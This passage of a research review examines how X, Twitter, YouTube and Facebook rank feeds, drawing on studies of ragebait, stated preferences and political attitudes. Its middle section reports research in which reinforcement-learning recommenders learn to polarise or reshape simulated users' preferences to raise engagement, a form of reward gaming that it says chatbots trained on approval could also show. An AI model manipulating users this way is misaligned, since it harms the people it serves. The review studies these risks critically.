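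In the August code, the boost adds 15 points to the usual reply weight of 5. This is probably the boost Bier meant, but it multiplies the weight by four rather than fifteen. A reply to anyone else's post still counts ten times as much as a like. In the earlier example of a user whose other engagements are all likes, replies to posts without the boost would contribute about 42% of the score instead of two-thirds.

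The boost could plausibly reduce ragebait by moving friends' posts above those of politicians and commentators, whom users often follow without being followed back. It does not help the model distinguish an angry reply from a friendly one, so a friend's infuriating post benefits too. X seems to have gone further since. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of a later release, a user named Mick reports that X now labels posts that push people to reply and that, according to X's description, such posts get no credit for predicted replies. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the rule is active. The rule also seems to target posts that ask for replies, but many provocative posts get replies without asking.

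No outside researchers appear to have published a test of Bier's claim that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. Musk promised in July that third-party reviewers would check whether the system X runs matches its public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). No results of such a review seem to be public. Outside researchers trained and ran X's scoring system before the August release and showed that the code works, but this reveals little about what users see. The reporter for Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* complained of still seeing a feed full of right-leaning trolls, but that is only one person's experience. Repeating the browser-extension study with feeds from after July 2026 would test the claim properly. It would also show whether the misalignment survived X's change to the Phoenix ranking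 system, since the existing data predate that change.

### What users say about the posts themselves

A questionnaire about values only indirectly measures what people want in a feed. Someone who cares about nature may not want to read about it on X, and someone who values tolerance may want to know about cases of intolerance. Milli, Carroll and colleagues instead asked users about individual posts (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025).

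In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, and covered the page until later. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, described their own, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was and whether it was hostile to the author's political opponents, and said how it made them feel about their own side and the other side.

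The next table shows the difference between the ranked and chronological tweets, in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much the chronological tweets differ from one another.

| Outcome | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
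| Happiness felt by readers, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's algorithm showed users angrier and more partisan tweets than a chronological timeline of the accounts they followed would have. Overall, users said they wanted to see the ranked tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones, and only the ranked political tweets were clearly less welcome. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked timeline, so ranking increased use more clearly than it gave users tweets they said they wanted to see.

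Milli and colleagues expected readers of the ranked tweets to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious. They reasoned that platforms keep the algorithms that bring people back, and that pleasant feelings bring people back. Readers did report feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. A platform that tests its algorithm only by whether people return would have had no reason to make readers less angry.

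The audit compares two sets of tweets at one moment, so it cannot show lasting effects on users. Its participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats. They rated about twenty tweets in a row, which is tiring and unlike ordinary scrolling. The algorithm also partly shapes the baseline, the chronological timeline, because people follow accounts that it has shown them. If users have also learned to write angrier tweets because these spread further, the baseline already reflects some of the algorithm's influence, and the comparison understates its total effect.

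### What happens when users choose

If engagement ranking gives people political posts they do not want, one alternative is to rank posts by what they say they want. Milli and colleagues tried this with the tweets they had collected. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more like it. They then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, breaking ties at random. The tweets in the new timeline expressed more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisanship than those in Twitter's timeline.

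The timeline based on users' stated preferences was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. It was less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Giving users what they ask for may therefore put them in an echo chamber, where most posts confirm what they already believe.

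This drawback may depend on details of the method. When the team broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not rise. The pool of candidate tweets was also small, and Twitter's algorithm had selected half of them for engagement, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. A platform has thousands of candidates and might find some polite tweets from the other side that users would welcome.

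Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, found no such narrowing, though under very different conditions. They studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who get news from social media. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them to show how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but did not engage with them more in the mock feed.

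Kim and colleagues then interviewed 20 participants, who designed a feed for a fictional user, choosing between a liberal activist, an undecided free thinker and a young conservative. They arranged posts from a stock of 15, discarding any they thought unsuitable, then compared the result with a feed that ordered the same 15 posts by total engagement. The participants' feeds ranked trustworthy sources higher, and they overlapped with the engagement feed less than random orderings did. They also kept about as much political variety as the engagement feed.

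This is weak evidence that people would choose variety for themselves, because the researchers had balanced the 15 posts politically and participants were designing for someone else while an interviewer listened. They were probably showing what they think a good feed looks like, whereas the users in Milli and colleagues' audit said what they wanted to see themselves. These two kinds of stated preference may differ from each other as much as they differ from behaviour.

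The study of young adults also cannot show how common the gap is. Of the 38 eligible participants, 34 had a gap, and Kim and colleagues excluded the other four because they wanted to interview people with one. But the criterion was easy to meet. Participants counted as having a gap if they engaged with low-quality news and gave that type of content one coin or less. An even split of ten coins among eight posts gives each 1.25, so one coin is only slightly below an average share.

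### Doubts about the measurements

People may exaggerate how caring and tolerant they are when they answer a questionnaire, so a feed that ignored their answers might reflect their real values better. The results from X are evidence against a simple version of this objection. Users' answers agreed with the accounts they followed and the posts they liked and reposted, and disagreed mainly with what they replied to. Invented answers would not match so much of their behaviour. But other people can see what users follow and repost, so users may also make those choices to look good.

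*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* offers better evidence, from an experiment that compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. If ideals were only for show, following them should not make a service more attractive. However, feeling better off is also self-reported, so the experiment does not fully answer the objection.

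The toxicity experiment mostly avoids this problem because it asked participants for a price instead of an opinion, and participants who exaggerated their distaste risked losing a paid task. Its mixed results suggest that people dislike some of the hostile posts they click on but do not mind others.

Language models introduce another source of error. If a model's mistakes were random, they would mostly weaken the correlations, and the true misalignment on X would be larger than estimated. Systematic mistakes are more worrying. If a model tends to find the value of security in any post about news, an algorithm that favours news would appear to favour security. Epstein and colleagues reduced this risk by training their model on human judgements and allowing for differences in how people interpret posts. Milli and colleagues had both readers and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, judge the tweets,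 and found the same general pattern with each. The two have different weaknesses, since readers may misjudge their opponents' emotions and GPT-4 saw only the text, not images or links.

The X study is also observational. It did not change the algorithm or assign posts to users, so it cannot show why posts about rules and tradition did better. Such posts may come from larger accounts, be shorter, or attract more likes from other people. The reason may not matter to a user who wants to know which posts X promotes, but it matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, because lowering the weight of replies would do little if something else is the cause.

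Users themselves cause part of the gap between what they click on and what they say they want. Lower-quality news draws more engagement even on platforms without ranking algorithms. The young adults in Kim and colleagues' study showed no preference for better sources in their reactions to a mock feed that no algorithm had personalised. In the toxicity experiment, the researchers decided who saw which posts, and hostile ones still attracted more clicks. Removing the ranking would therefore leave much of the gap. The audits of Twitter and X estimate how much ranking adds to it, since both start from the accounts users chose to follow. Ranking added most to the gap for anger in political tweets and much less for Schwartz's values.

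## Whether a feed gains by changing its users

The surveys and audits above measure how well a feed serves users' existing preferences. But preferences change, partly because of what people see, and a change caused by what the system shows is called a preference shift. If some kinds of user are more profitable than others, a feed could raise engagement by turning users into those kinds.

### Taste, persuasion and manipulation

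Suppose a feed plays a few jazz recordings to someone who has only listened to pop, and a year later they listen mostly to jazz. If the recordings revealed a taste the person already had, the feed gained information about its user without changing their preferences. If repeated listening taught them to enjoy jazz, the feed changed their preferences, and most people would call that a good change. A record of clicks would look the same in both cases, and the listener may not know which one happened.

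Persuasion changes people by giving them reasons they can assess. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, do not want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. It is harder to judge whether a feed has changed someone in this way, because the feed selects which evidence they see. If it shows a user ten accurate reports of accidents at nuclear plants and none about deaths from coal, each report is a good reason to worry about nuclear power, but the fact that the feed showed only those reports is not.

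Manipulation changes people in a way that bypasses their judgement, usually for someone else's benefit. Suppose a feed shows a user posts that make them so angry with a political party that they respond to almost every post about it. Their behaviour is then easier to predict. This can happen even if the posts are true, the anger is justified and no engineer planned it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, propose a test that does not depend on anyone's intentions. It compares the feed's recommendations with those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two differ in any situation, the feed exploits what they call user tampering. A feed that shows infuriating posts only because the user will click on them today passes the test. A feed fails if it shows posts that get fewer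 clicks today because they make the user angrier and likely to click more next week. It would also fail if it gave a user a taste for jazz, at the expense of clicks today, because jazz fans listen for hours. The test identifies how a change came about, but deciding whether it was wrong requires a further judgement, such as whether the user would accept the change if they knew its cause.

### Why planning ahead can favour a change

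Most ranking systems score a post by the response to that post. A system that plans over many steps scores it by the total response expected over a longer period, which can reverse the order. Suppose item A produces 0.5 units of engagement at every step, while item B produces 0.4 at first but changes the user so that every later step produces 0.8. A one-step system picks A, but B produces more in total over two steps (1.2 against 1.0) and over ten (7.6 against 5.0).

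Engineers usually build such planning with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns which of them lead to the most reward over time. They often make later rewards count for less, by multiplying the reward by a factor γ for each step of delay. With no limit on the number of steps, B is better if

0.4 + 0.8γ/(1 − γ) > 0.5/(1 − γ)

which holds whenever γ is above 0.25. A system therefore needs very little foresight to choose B. The 0.8 is also only a quantity of engagement, and would be the same if B were a jazz recording or an insult.

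A one-step system has no incentive to change a user's taste by showing B, but it may still do so, for example while trying out unfamiliar items. It then serves the new taste.

### How a short-sighted system can still be trained to change users

Krueger and colleagues found that short-sighted training may not remove the incentive to change users. A system judged on predicting clicks can improve by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. It can make them easier to predict by changing individual users' interests, or by driving some users away and attracting others. The researchers call an incentive hidden if the training method keeps a system from learning to act on it, and revealed if the system could learn to do so.

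A very small test of when incentives stay hidden has a program play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point now and subtracts a full point at the next step. Always defecting therefore averages −0.5 points per step, compared with 0 for always cooperating. A properly short-sighted program should still defect, and simple one-step learners did.

The team then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although each was still rewarded only for the present step, because the replacement favoured copies that benefited from their own earlier moves. Programs trained with another method, Q-learning, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs without any such replacement. They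 mostly repeated their last move, so they tended to be cooperating when they received the rewards for earlier cooperation, and they credited those rewards to the current move instead of the earlier one.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed in which seeing an article always increases interest in its topic, and people use the service more if they like the top article. Population-based training improved prediction accuracy faster, and it also changed users' interests faster and further. Because the simulation guaranteed some change in interests, the experiment shows that the training method affected the amount of change. They also tried rotating the programs among separate groups of users, so that no program could benefit from its own past influence. This worked in the small tests but not in the simulated feed.

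Social media companies do something similar to population-based training when they compare versions of a feed over several months and keep the one whose users are most active. Even if each version ranks posts one step at a time, a version that happens to show more of item B will have more active users by the end of the test, and the company will keep it without knowing why it did better.

### Simulated users who become easier to please

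Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a long-horizon system would learn such a strategy by itself. Their simulated feed makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Posts from the opposing side make users more partisan, so they click more often on posts from their own side, up to 75% of the time.

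A Q-learning system found a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed posts from the opposite side, although the user clicked on few of them. In the second half, it showed posts from the user's own side. It could not polarise centrists, so it showed them what they liked.

By a rough estimate, the system can gain clicks overall by showing right-wing posts to the strong left user. Showing seven of them loses about 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 clicks. If they raise the user's click rate on left-wing posts from 40% to the maximum, the system gains 15 × 0.35, or about 5.3 clicks, over the last 15 posts.

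A much cruder program, which recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the best-performing source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this a further reason for concern, because training repeatedly settled on the polarising strategy even though a safer one did about as well. The result also suggests that a company could give up tampering without losing much. The polarising strategy depends on the assumption that opposing views polarise people, which Kasirzadeh and Evans based on earlier research and describe as greatly simplified.

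In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose a way to check, before a company launches a new feed, whether it would shift users' preferences. They train a model on past records of what users saw and chose, and have it infer the preferences behind each choice. The model can then simulate a user by predicting a choice from the new feed, adding that choice to the history, updating the preferences and repeating.

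To decide which shifts are suspicious, Carroll and colleagues score each chosen item by its value to the user's current preferences, to their initial preferences, and to the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. They treat the random feed as an approximation to having no recommender. A penalised feed maximises the sum of all three scores, while an ordinary one maximises only the first. In a simulation where some preferences make people's choices more predictable, the results were:

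| Feed | Value to current preferences (engagement) | Value to initial preferences | Value to preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon feed earned the most engagement by changing users' preferences so that they liked items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The one-step feed shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalty largely prevented this shift. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting loss of engagement slight, but engagement was about 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-horizon feed. A company that switched from one-step ranking to the penalised feed would lose only 8% of its engagement.

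The method also worked when the team trained the penalised feed on the learned model of users instead of the simulated users themselves. But they had designed the simulation so that a feed would gain by manipulating users, and they caution that real preferences change in more complicated ways. Their measures are also deliberately conservative. They would penalise a feed that led its users to love jazz, because the users would not have wanted so much of it with their original preferences or with those they would have developed under a random feed.

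All three papers rely on theory or simulated users. They show that the incentive to change users can exist and that standard methods can find it, but not that any real feed has changed its users for profit. Krueger and colleagues note that the problem can arise in any system trained on human feedback, including chatbots trained on user approval.

### What deployed feeds optimise

Some feeds use long-horizon ranking, but far from all do. X's published ranking score is a one-step score because its terms concern the viewer's response to the post being ranked. Systems that sell places by auction are designed around short-term results, according to *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023). *RecoMind* (2025) describes a video platform's reinforcement-learning system, which looks ahead within a session. The paper calls the move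 away from conventional training costly and risky.

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes YouTube's existing ranking as short-sighted and reports a live test of a replacement that maximised engagement over several days. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes another YouTube system from 2019, which used reinforcement learning to nominate candidate videos. It was one of several nominators, a separate model ranked the results, and the main measure of success was viewing time. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) reports that YouTube had fully launched a ranking system that optimises long-term satisfaction across whole lists of videos. The system combines predictions of users' behaviour, so it still largely infers satisfaction from what people do.

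Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, tested a system that estimates the long-term value of the relationship between a user and a creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that the system raised watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021% in a two-month test on a fifth of users. The paper attributes these gains to stronger relationships between users and creators. Growing attached to a creator is a preference shift, though possibly a welcome one. Kuaishou has also tested a system for its search engine that is intended to bring people back. *SaFRO* (2026) evaluated it partly with a simulator that predicts whether a user will return the next day, because past records cannot show how users would have responded to different results.

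A system that looks ahead can increase watch time and retention by changing people, but also by avoiding repetition or by trying new topics to learn what someone likes. These gains therefore do not show that the systems work by changing people.

### Evidence from YouTube

The best-studied claim about feeds changing their users is that YouTube's recommendations radicalise them. Early research mostly supported it. *Systematic review*, an overview of research on YouTube and problematic content, found that six of seven studies implicated the recommender in pathways to extremist material. But *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) summarises a study by Ledwich and Zaitsev of about 800 political channels, which found that recommendations favoured mainstream and politically neutral ones.

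One reason for the disagreement is that some audits, including Ledwich and Zaitsev's, used accounts with no viewing history. For *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues instead trained 100,000 automated accounts, each on 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum. The accounts then followed the "up next" recommendations for up to 20 videos. The first video on the homepage matched the account's own category 58% of the time for very left-wing accounts and 65.5% for very right-wing ones. But recommendations hardly became more extreme as the accounts followed them. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for very right-wing accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left-wing ones.

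Haroon and colleagues also found that channels on published lists of problematic content made up at most 2.5% of recommendations, yet more than 32% of accounts encountered them. Both figures can be true because a 2.5% chance at each of 20 independent steps gives about a 40% chance of at least one encounter. The lists are also broad, covering socialist and religious conservative channels as well as QAnon, so an encounter does not necessarily involve extremism.

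An account that follows every recommendation shows what YouTube offers, but not what a person would have watched without recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by having automated accounts copy real people's viewing. It used the histories of 125 users from a large US panel, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each user, four accounts watched the same 60 videos from the user's history. One then watched the next 60 videos the user had chosen, while the others followed the top recommendation, random sidebar recommendations or random homepage recommendations.

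On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the user. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history began copying a moderate user's viewing. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. In *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, Brown (2024) presented the research as evidence against the idea that algorithms drive political dysfunction.

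This is strong evidence that YouTube's recommender was not pushing far-right viewers further right at that time. It is weaker evidence about preference shifts, because an automated account has no preferences to change. The accounts copied the choices of real people, who may have acquired their tastes partly from years of earlier recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the difference between a user's viewing and the recommended viewing to the user's preferences, but they cannot tell where those preferences came from. Their data also cover only desktop viewing, and only after YouTube made changes in 2019 to reduce harmful recommendations.

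The theory predicts a shift towards whatever tastes are easiest to satisfy, which may be mainstream rather than extreme. Another study in the survey of recommender systems found that YouTube's recommendation trails led to popular videos and increasingly replaced sad content with happier content. If such trails gradually made people's tastes more alike, an audit for radicalisation would not detect the change.

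### Why short experiments cannot settle slow change

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of the experiments, participants chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, the site offered one group three videos that agreed with it and one that disagreed, while the other group got two of each.

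Slanted recommendations raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. But random clicking would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so the change in which videos were offered can explain these results even if viewers' tastes stayed the same.

Slanted recommendations barely changed political attitudes. The largest significant effect was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, among moderates in one experiment who had started with a conservative video. The starting video had larger effects on moderates, so their opinions could change. In the fourth experiment, some participants watched videos that became steadily more extreme, and this did not substantially radicalise them either.

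Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes. The first three experiments could reliably detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04. Suppose each session moves a person by 0.001. Experiments of this size could not detect that, but if the effects accumulated over 200 sessions, the person would move by 0.2, a large change on this scale. If half of the accumulated effect faded before each new session, the total would never exceed 0.002. Data from a single session cannot show which of these happens, and Liu and colleagues say their study does not address long-term exposure. Small average effects may also hide larger ones in a few people. Researchers quoted in Paul's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* warned that even slight amplification can do damage across so many users and over time.

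The experiment's recommendations also followed a fixed rule, so it lacked the feedback that the theoretical papers describe, in which a long-horizon feed learns from how each user responds and adjusts its later choices. Field experiments on feeds and political attitudes last longer and use real platforms, but attitudes are only part of what a feed might change. Only a platform, or researchers working with one, could run a direct test. It would randomly assign users to one-step or long-horizon ranking for a year, and every few months offer both groups the same unranked selection of posts. If the two groups' choices from that selection came to differ, the ranking would have changed what users wanted.

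## What feed experiments show about political attitudes

Researchers who experiment with feeds on real platforms have mostly measured political attitudes. People often use their results to argue that ranking changes which posts users see, that those posts change what users think or feel, and that this change harms public life. These are three separate claims, because a feed could show someone twice as many angry posts without changing any of their opinions, or change an opinion, such as how urgent they think inflation is, without harming anyone. The main experiments test the first two claims, but none directly measures harm to public life.

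Many feed experiments measure affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the opposing party and its supporters. Researchers often ask people how warmly they feel towards the other side on a scale from 0 to 100.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on a series of experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta paid for the research but could not censor the findings, and the lead academics had the final say over the text. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that tested ranking most directly. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, some consenting users, chosen at random, saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept their usual ranked feeds.

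Their feeds changed a great deal. The research team's announcement, published in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*, gives these figures:

| Type of content | Average share of Facebook feed | Change with chronological feed | Average share of Instagram feed | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
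| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

The changes are relative. Untrustworthy sources, for example, went from roughly 2.6% of a Facebook feed to 4.4%. Facebook's algorithm had shown people more incivility than a chronological feed would, but less politics and less from untrustworthy sources. It had also favoured posts from like-minded sources. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that their share fell from 53.7% to 48.1% in the chronological feed. People with that feed spent about a fifth less time on the platform, and some spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

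Guess and colleagues confirmed that ranking changes what people see, but they found no significant effect of three months without it on affective polarisation, polarisation over issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

Other experiments in the project changed specific parts of the feed, with similar results. Removing reshared posts cut the political news in people's Facebook feeds by more than half. Participants knew less about the news afterwards but were no less polarised. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment that reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some of the 23,377 users in the study and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports the same result from removing political advertisements for six weeks.

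*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), the project's most recent paper, describes an experiment that cut exposure to sources of repeated misinformation by about 70%. The reduction also had no measurable effect on beliefs or attitudes, even among people who had seen a lot of such content. But the change was small for most participants. It removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day, according to University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). It also applied only to sources that Meta's fact-checkers had caught at least twice, so misleading posts from other sources remained in both groups' feeds.

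Meta drew a broader conclusion from the first papers than the academics did. According to a computer scientist quoted by Scimex, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said they showed little evidence that social media causes harmful affective polarisation. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, said only that changing the algorithm for a few months was unlikely to change people's political attitudes. They did not know whether this was because the experiments were too short, the platforms had already been around for years, or people also get information elsewhere.

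### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Facebook's ranked feed differed from its ordinary one for part of the 2020 experiment. Around the start of November 2020, Meta began to introduce 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit false claims about the election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using another dataset from Meta, they estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% while the changes were probably in force.

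A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Guess and colleagues found that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures had cut such content by 24% throughout the experiment, and only in ranked feeds, then without them the ranked feed would have had about 22% less of it than the chronological one. The true figure for ordinary ranking is probably between 22% and 41%, because the measures began more than a month into the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge of election misinformation could have inflated their estimate. Even so, readers can't assume that Facebook's usual algorithm filters out misinformation as well as the one in the experiment did.

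The emergency measures' effect on the attitude results is harder to judge. With ordinary ranking, the two feeds would have differed less in untrustworthy content, which gives no reason to expect a larger effect on beliefs. But Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures* reports that the measures were also meant to slow viral posts and moderate inflammatory ones more. If the ranked feed was calmer than usual, leaving it would have made less difference than at other times. Outsiders can't check this because the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are not public.

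Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook used at the time, and had warned in their paper that a different algorithm might give different results. They said their overall conclusions still stood, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, agreed that Facebook had announced them publicly but said the researchers had not discussed them much.

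Wagner had already criticised the collaboration in 2023. He said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence, although he considered the studies rigorous. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), González-Bailón and Lazer, two of the academics involved, reject the charge that such research gives companies control over how variables are coded.

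### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Because X let its users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, researchers could run a similar experiment without the company's help. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,965 active US users who completed the study in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Around 85% said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

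Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore separately test the effects of switching the algorithm on for people who had been without it and switching it off for people who had been using it. Guess and colleagues had tested only the effect of switching it off.

Switching the algorithm on moved political opinions in a conservative direction. These are the averages after seven weeks, before any statistical adjustment:

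| | Stayed chronological | Algorithm switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of policy priorities that matched Republican ones | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative towards Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
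| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

An index of all the questions about policy and current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). That would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Party loyalty and affective polarisation did not change. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to establish this.

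Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of the political attitudes. The sample for this comparison was about three times as large, so the researchers would very probably have detected a reversal of the same size.

To explain the difference, Gauthier and colleagues examined what each feed contained, using a browser extension that some participants installed to record the first 100 posts in both feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0%. The ranked feed therefore still had more liberal posts than conservative ones, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The feeds differed more in who wrote the posts. News organisations' accounts made up 11.3% of the ranked feed, compared with 26.7% of the chronological one, while political activists' accounts made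 up 27.3%, compared with 21.5%.

People who had the algorithm switched on also began to follow more conservative activists. As a result, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm introduces people to accounts they then choose to follow. Someone who later turns the algorithm off still sees posts from those accounts, so their opinions may not move back.

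The table partly supports this explanation. After seven weeks, people who had just switched to the algorithm held opinions close to those of people who had used it all along, as expected if the newcomers were catching up. If the explanation is right, long-term users of the algorithm should also follow conservative accounts more often than people on the chronological feed. They did, but only by 9.8% to 8.0%, and this difference could easily be due to chance because fewer than half of the participants shared the names of the accounts they followed. The experiment randomly assigned feeds but not the accounts people followed, so it can't prove that following those accounts changed anyone's opinions.

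The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been easier to influence. They were slightly older, more often had a college degree and used X more for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to make them more alike, and the results held. They could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

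A chronological feed changes many things at once, so researchers can't tell from a comparison with it which type of post affects people. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one type of post. *Science* published the work in 2025 under a different title.

The researchers recruited US users of X in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign. A browser extension intercepted each user's For You feed, and a language model scored every political post on eight attitudes that earlier researchers had identified as threats to democracy. These include hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The extension could move any post that expressed at least four of the eight. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants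 saw before the extension began moving them.

The experiment lasted ten days, and feeds were unchanged for the first three. For the next seven, one group had these posts moved far down the feed, and another had extra ones inserted from the feeds of other participants. Each group had its own comparison group with an unchanged feed. In total, 1,256 people completed the study.

The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties in the United States. Nobody has shown that the effect lasts, so this comparison does not mean that a week of reranking undoes three years of change. Changes in anger and sadness appeared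 in short surveys inside the feed but not in the survey afterwards.

The estimates are also imprecise. The first could be from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and the second from 0.17 to 4.79. The researchers cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% in one experiment and raised it by only 23% in the other, yet the effects were about the same size. Adding a few hostile posts may matter as much as removing many, or the similarity may be a coincidence. Participants are unlikely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because 74% noticed no effect on their experience of X and others guessed changes the researchers had not made.

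This experiment is good evidence that hostile political posts affect how people feel about the other party. It does not show that X's algorithm makes people more hostile than a chronological feed would, because both control groups' feeds used X's own ranking. The researchers also found no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes, so a platform might be able to show fewer of these posts without losing much engagement, though a larger study could still find a small loss.

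### Why the results differ

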